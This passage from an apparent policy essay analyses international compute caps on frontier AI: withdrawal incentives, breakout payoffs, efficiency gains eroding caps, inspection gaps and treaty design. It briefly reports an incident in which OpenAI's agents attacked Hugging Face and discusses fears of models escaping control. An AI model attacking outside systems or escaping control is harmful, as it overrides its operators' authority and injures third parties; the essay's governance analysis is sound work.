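| Large clusters only at declared sites | Yes | For very large sites; hardly for small ones |
| A chip register every 90 days | Yes, by publishing it | They could check parts of it against sales records |
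| No research that advances general AI | Yes, through its own laws | Barely |
| No unapproved chip sales abroad | Yes | Partly, from trade records |

A state that left an AI agreement could keep nearly all the restraints on AI development, but it could not by itself keep the arrangements that show others it is keeping them.

### Which causes of restraint carry over

The reasons that kept states within lapsed nuclear limits do not apply equally to AI limits. Lack of means is the weakest reason for a major power under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, which a site like Colossus 2 would exceed in about 22 minutes. A shortage of chips could keep a large state below a much higher cap, such as 10²⁸ FLOP, and might keep a small state below either cap.

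A chip shortage would matter more over time. Under the draft, parties would adopt a presumption against selling AI chips to outsiders, and Scher and colleagues say that chips typically last only a few years. They also say that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors. A state without its own factories would therefore gradually lose computing capacity after leaving. China has a domestic chip industry, though a smaller one, and the United States has Nvidia, which designs most AI chips but depends on factories abroad. If Washington left and Taiwan kept to the agreement's rules, American companies could keep their existing chips but struggle to replace them. It is uncertain, however, whether Taiwan would side with the coalition against Washington.

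A state's fear of its own AI has no close counterpart in the missile cases. Governments worried about accidents with their own warheads, but they didn't expect an extra warhead to turn on them. If a government believes that a larger model might escape its control, it has a reason to hold back that doesn't depend on a treaty, inspectors or what its rival is doing. That reason would survive an exit better than any other. But a government that afraid would probably not leave, unless the quarrel was about something else, such as inspections. Scher and colleagues accept that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt. Most of the companies' pauses in 2026 followed accidents, which suggests that fear is most likely to lead to restraint just after something has gone wrong.

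Objections to foreign inspectors would be a very likely reason for leaving. Under the draft, inspectors would see a developer's code and training data, and rivals would learn from its register where every large cluster is. The draft also authorizes strikes on clusters, so the register could serve as a target list. Russia and Iran both complained that inspections helped their enemies plan attacks, and the draft's own text would support that complaint. The draft offers less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, but these may not be enough. However, objecting to inspectors does not give a state a reason to keep the cap after it leaves.

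A state that left an AI agreement might keep to its limits because it wanted a say in the next agreement. Reagan kept to the SALT limits partly to protect the next round of talks. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) proposes that the parties use the first five years of a compute cap to agree on when to relax it. A state that had walked out over inspections would have an interest in that negotiation and might keep to the cap so that the others would let it take part. But it would earn less goodwill than Reagan did, because Soviet satellites could watch the United States dismantle submarines, while a government would have little evidence that its companies had trained nothing above 10²⁴ FLOP.

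### How much a state could gain by breaking out

In the repeated game used for the nuclear cases, fear of the rival's response was enough to maintain restraint when d^L ≥ (T − R) / (T − P). Here L is the number of periods before the rival responds, d is the weight on the next period, and T, R and P are the payoffs for exceeding the limit alone, mutual restraint and mutual build-up. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9, restraint held with a delay of six periods.

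If the prize rises to T = 20 and the other values stay the same, the right-hand side becomes 17/19, or about 0.895. Since 0.9 is just above that and 0.9² is 0.81, a state with d = 0.9 would keep the limit if its rival responds after one period but exceed it if the rival responds after two. Keeping the limit is still worth 30 in total, while exceeding it is worth 29 with a one-period delay and about 46 with a two-period delay. A state with d = 0.7 would exceed the limit even with a one-period delay.

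With a prize that large, leaving the agreement would probably end restraint, because the inspectors who kept the delay short would be gone. This conclusion depends heavily on whether 20 is a sensible number.

#### Reasons to expect a large prize

Scher and colleagues argue that a superintelligence that obeyed its makers could give them unrivalled economic, military or technological power. They also describe a feedback loop in which AI systems take over AI research and become far better than people within months or a few years. If that is right, a small head start could grow quickly, and a rival that found out late could not catch up. The game assumes that the rival's response brings both sides down to P. If the rival can no longer catch up, the state that broke out keeps its advantage for good, and the condition overstates the prospects for restraint.

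#### Reasons to doubt it

A state gains very little by slightly exceeding a low cap on training compute. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of them free to download. A state that secretly trained a model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would get something like a model it could have downloaded for free. Any large advantage would come only after a long programme of much larger runs, and rivals would have that whole time to notice.

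In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other, with a much smaller payoff for cheating. Each country gets 2.5 from a mutual pause, 1.0 from a race and 3.2 from a secret advance that the other fails to answer. A country then prefers to comply if the chance of being caught in time is at least (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or 32 percent. With payoffs of 20 for a secret advance, 3 for a mutual pause and 1 for a race, the same formula gives 89 percent. Satellites and spies might provide a 32 percent chance of detection after inspectors had left, but 89 percent would be hard to reach even with inspectors on site.

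Overtaking the leader may not be decisive, either. In Gan's main example, if the country behind secretly keeps advancing throughout a 36-month pause and nobody responds, it passes the leader, which has stopped. But the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, because most of the follower's progress came from copying the leader and it has nobody to copy once it is ahead.

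These results depend on the inputs, and Gan says there is no evidence to guide two of the most important ones, the value of surviving and the value of control. The model is useful for showing what the disagreement is about but can't settle it.

The danger of the technology itself might also reduce the gain from breaking out. Say a state that breaks out gains 20 if it keeps control of its AI and loses 50 if it doesn't, with P still at 1. If it puts the chance of losing control at 10 percent, T falls to 13 and restraint still survives a delay of only one period. At 25 percent, T is 2.5, which is less than the state gets from mutual restraint, so it is no longer tempted to break out. Since a fairly small difference in fear can decide whether a state is tempted, it is risky to rely on a rival's fears without knowing quite how strong they are.

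A prize of 20 looks too high for the first run over a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP but may be about right for a programme that nobody stops. A state that left the agreement might then drift over the limit at first without much consequence, while its rivals tried to work out whether it meant to go further.

Keeping limits after leaving an agreement gets harder over time. In Gan's example, the country behind would need 12 months to catch up if the leading country stopped. Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so catching up would take 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. As this margin shrinks, the monitoring needed to deter cheating gets more expensive, and after 18.9 months it costs more than the agreement is worth to the parties. After an exit, the margin would shrink in the same way and monitoring would be worse.

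### A cap that loses its effect

A state could leave an AI agreement, honestly keep to its compute limit and still end up with far more capable AI, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation. They measure this progress with effective compute, the amount of computation that training would have needed to reach the same result with the methods of a chosen starting year. If methods improve by a factor of g each year, a fixed cap allows gᵗ times the original effective compute after t years.

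Scher and colleagues take g to be about 3, from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others. An average like that hides sudden jumps. The same study credits one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, with a 7.2-fold saving, nearly two years' progress at once. A rate of 6 shows how much depends on the estimate:

| Time under a fixed cap | Threefold yearly gain | Sixfold yearly gain |
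|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 times | 6 times |
| 2 years | 9 times | 36 times |
| 3 years | 27 times | 216 times |
| 5 years | 243 times | 7,776 times |

At the threefold rate, after five years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match one of 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the original methods. To hold capability steady, the coalition would have to cut its cap to about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP after two years. Over the same two years, the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall from 16 H100s to fewer than two, and after about two and a half years it would have to be less than one. Scher and colleagues also conclude that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, but they don't think governments should monitor them.

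Arms control has faced a mild version of this problem. The Soviet Union added warheads under SALT II's cap on launchers, but doing so took seven years and a lot of material. Better AI training methods can spread more easily, through a paper or a person who knows them.

Progress might slow under a cap, since researchers need computing power to test their ideas. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* mentions that need and the small number of people able to advance the frontier. It also predicts that AI will automate much of the research, which would speed progress up. Past rates of progress come from years when companies trained ever larger models, so they may be a poor guide to the rate under a cap.

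The draft would also restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips, but not on particular uses such as medical diagnosis. Parties would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. The technical body would also test models trained within the limits to find out whether 10²⁴ FLOP produced more capable models than before, and could lower the cap if it did.

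Almost none of this would remain in place after a state left. The state could sincerely announce that it was keeping the 10²⁴ FLOP cap while quietly dropping the research restrictions, which outsiders can hardly observe. An assessor who checked only the FLOP total would report full adherence for years, even as the cap lost its effect. Assessors should therefore check what a departing state promises about research, because a promise to keep only the cap covers the part of the agreement that loses value fastest.

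### Staying in and exceeding the limit

The opposite may be more likely. A government could remain a party, attend the meetings and update the register while a company or a secret programme trains above the cap.

If a company breaks the limit without the government's knowledge, the draft requires the government to report the run and halt it as soon as it finds out. A government that does so has arguably kept its word, even though a company in its territory broke the limit. An assessor therefore needs to know the date on which officials found out. This could be hard to establish, given that OpenAI took days to learn that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

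The draft presumes that any unauthorized development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence. No arms treaty treats one warhead over the limit as preparation for a nuclear attack. The presumption means the coalition doesn't have to argue about intentions, but a company's miscounted training run could give another country grounds for sabotage.

Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. At the speed they assume, 1,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days and 100 would take about four months. So the secret state sites inspectors are least likely to find are big enough to break the rule, but much too small for the long programme that would make breaking it worthwhile.

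The enforcement rules also have a gap, because a challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, on which the United States and China sit. Either could therefore veto an inspection of its own suspected site and block a formal finding that it had violated the agreement. The other would still have its own intelligence agencies, sanctions and, as a last resort, Protective Actions, which need no prior vote. The rules are strict for small countries, but the United States and China would have to monitor each other much as they would without a treaty.

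The draft's exit terms give a government good reason to prefer secret violation to open withdrawal. A state that leaves openly has to give up its chips and accept a standing threat of attack, while one that stays and cheats keeps its chips as long as nobody catches it. Finke argues more generally that an agreement which leaves its members too little freedom makes violations more likely.

### Drafting choices and their costs

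#### Suspension

Like New START, the draft has no suspension clause. Such a clause could specify which duties a party may stop performing and for how long. For example, it might let a state close a site to inspectors for 60 days while the cap stayed in force.

Sixty days without inspectors matter far more for AI than for missiles, because a site like Colossus 2 could complete 40 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in that time. The draft's remedy for chips that inspectors can't verify is to switch them off. Drafters could extend this to any site closed to inspectors, and a rival could check from space that the site was off. The shutdown would also affect everyone who uses the site for something harmless. This is partly intended, since it would make a government reluctant to close a large commercial data centre to inspectors.

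#### Notice and duration

Scher and colleagues want 12 months' notice of withdrawal and Finke recommends four, because they are guarding against different dangers. The 12 months protect the remaining parties from the one that leaves by giving them time to supervise the removal of its chips. Finke worries that a country outside the agreement could buy enough chips to catch up, in which case members would need to get out quickly. Finke bases the four months on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, and would leave out the withdrawal clause altogether if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

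Drafters could combine the two, requiring short notice when a state cites an outsider as its reason for leaving and long notice otherwise, but this would lead to arguments over which applies. They could also borrow from the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which requires 12 months' notice and keeps a departing state bound for as long as it is fighting a war, which is when a state would most want to leave.

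The draft agreement has no end date, while Finke suggests a five-year term that could be extended by two years. A fixed term gives a dissatisfied state a reason to wait instead of leaving. But companies that expect the agreement to lapse can spend its last year preparing to train as soon as it does. In Gan's main example, cooperation lasts 18.9 months, much less than five years, though halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months.

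#### Monitoring after exit

A treaty can say that some duties continue after a party leaves. The draft uses such a clause to require a departing state to give up its chips. A milder version would let the state keep its hardware but require it to keep the cameras running and the register up to date for a year or two after withdrawal. More governments might accept that, and a state that meant to stay within the cap could prove it.

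Such a clause works only if the departing state cooperates. A state that wanted to break the limit would remove the cameras, as Iran ended its extra monitoring in 2021, though their removal would at least be an early warning. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that don't depend on the departing state's cooperation, such as switches that let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters, or placing data centres in third countries that could seize them. But a government would have to accept these measures when it joined.

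#### Separating the limits from the inspections

Drafters could put the cap in one treaty and the inspections in another, each with its own withdrawal clause. A state that no longer accepted inspections could then leave the second treaty and remain legally bound by the cap. This would avoid the dispute that arose over New START about whether a state's continued restraint was legally required or voluntary. Scher and colleagues expect that governments would in practice cover AI through several agreements, as they did with nuclear weapons.

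Letting a party leave the inspections but keep the limits would suit missile launchers better than AI training runs, because it makes inspections easier to drop, and a training cap is nearly impossible to check without them. Governments might end up with a treaty they had all signed but could not verify, which would reassure people more than it should. A separate exit makes more sense for limits that outsiders can check without inspections, such as a ceiling on the size of data centres or an agreed shutdown.

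#### Thresholds that can change

A fixed cap loses its effect as methods become more efficient, so the draft makes its thresholds easy to revise. The head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would endanger security. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either the United States or China can veto it. That is quick for a treaty, but it lets either country block any tightening, and a country whose researchers had just found a more efficient method would have a motive to block it. Drafters could instead have the cap fall by a set factor each year unless the council votes to stop it. They would have to guess the factor, and if they guessed too high, they would ban harmless work.

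Revision also makes it harder to judge whether a state that has left is still keeping the limits. Suppose it leaves when the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP, and the coalition then lowers the cap to 10²³. A training run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP would be within the old cap but five times the new one, so the state could claim to be keeping the limit and its former partners could claim that it was not. The agreement should specify which cap would apply to a state after it leaves.
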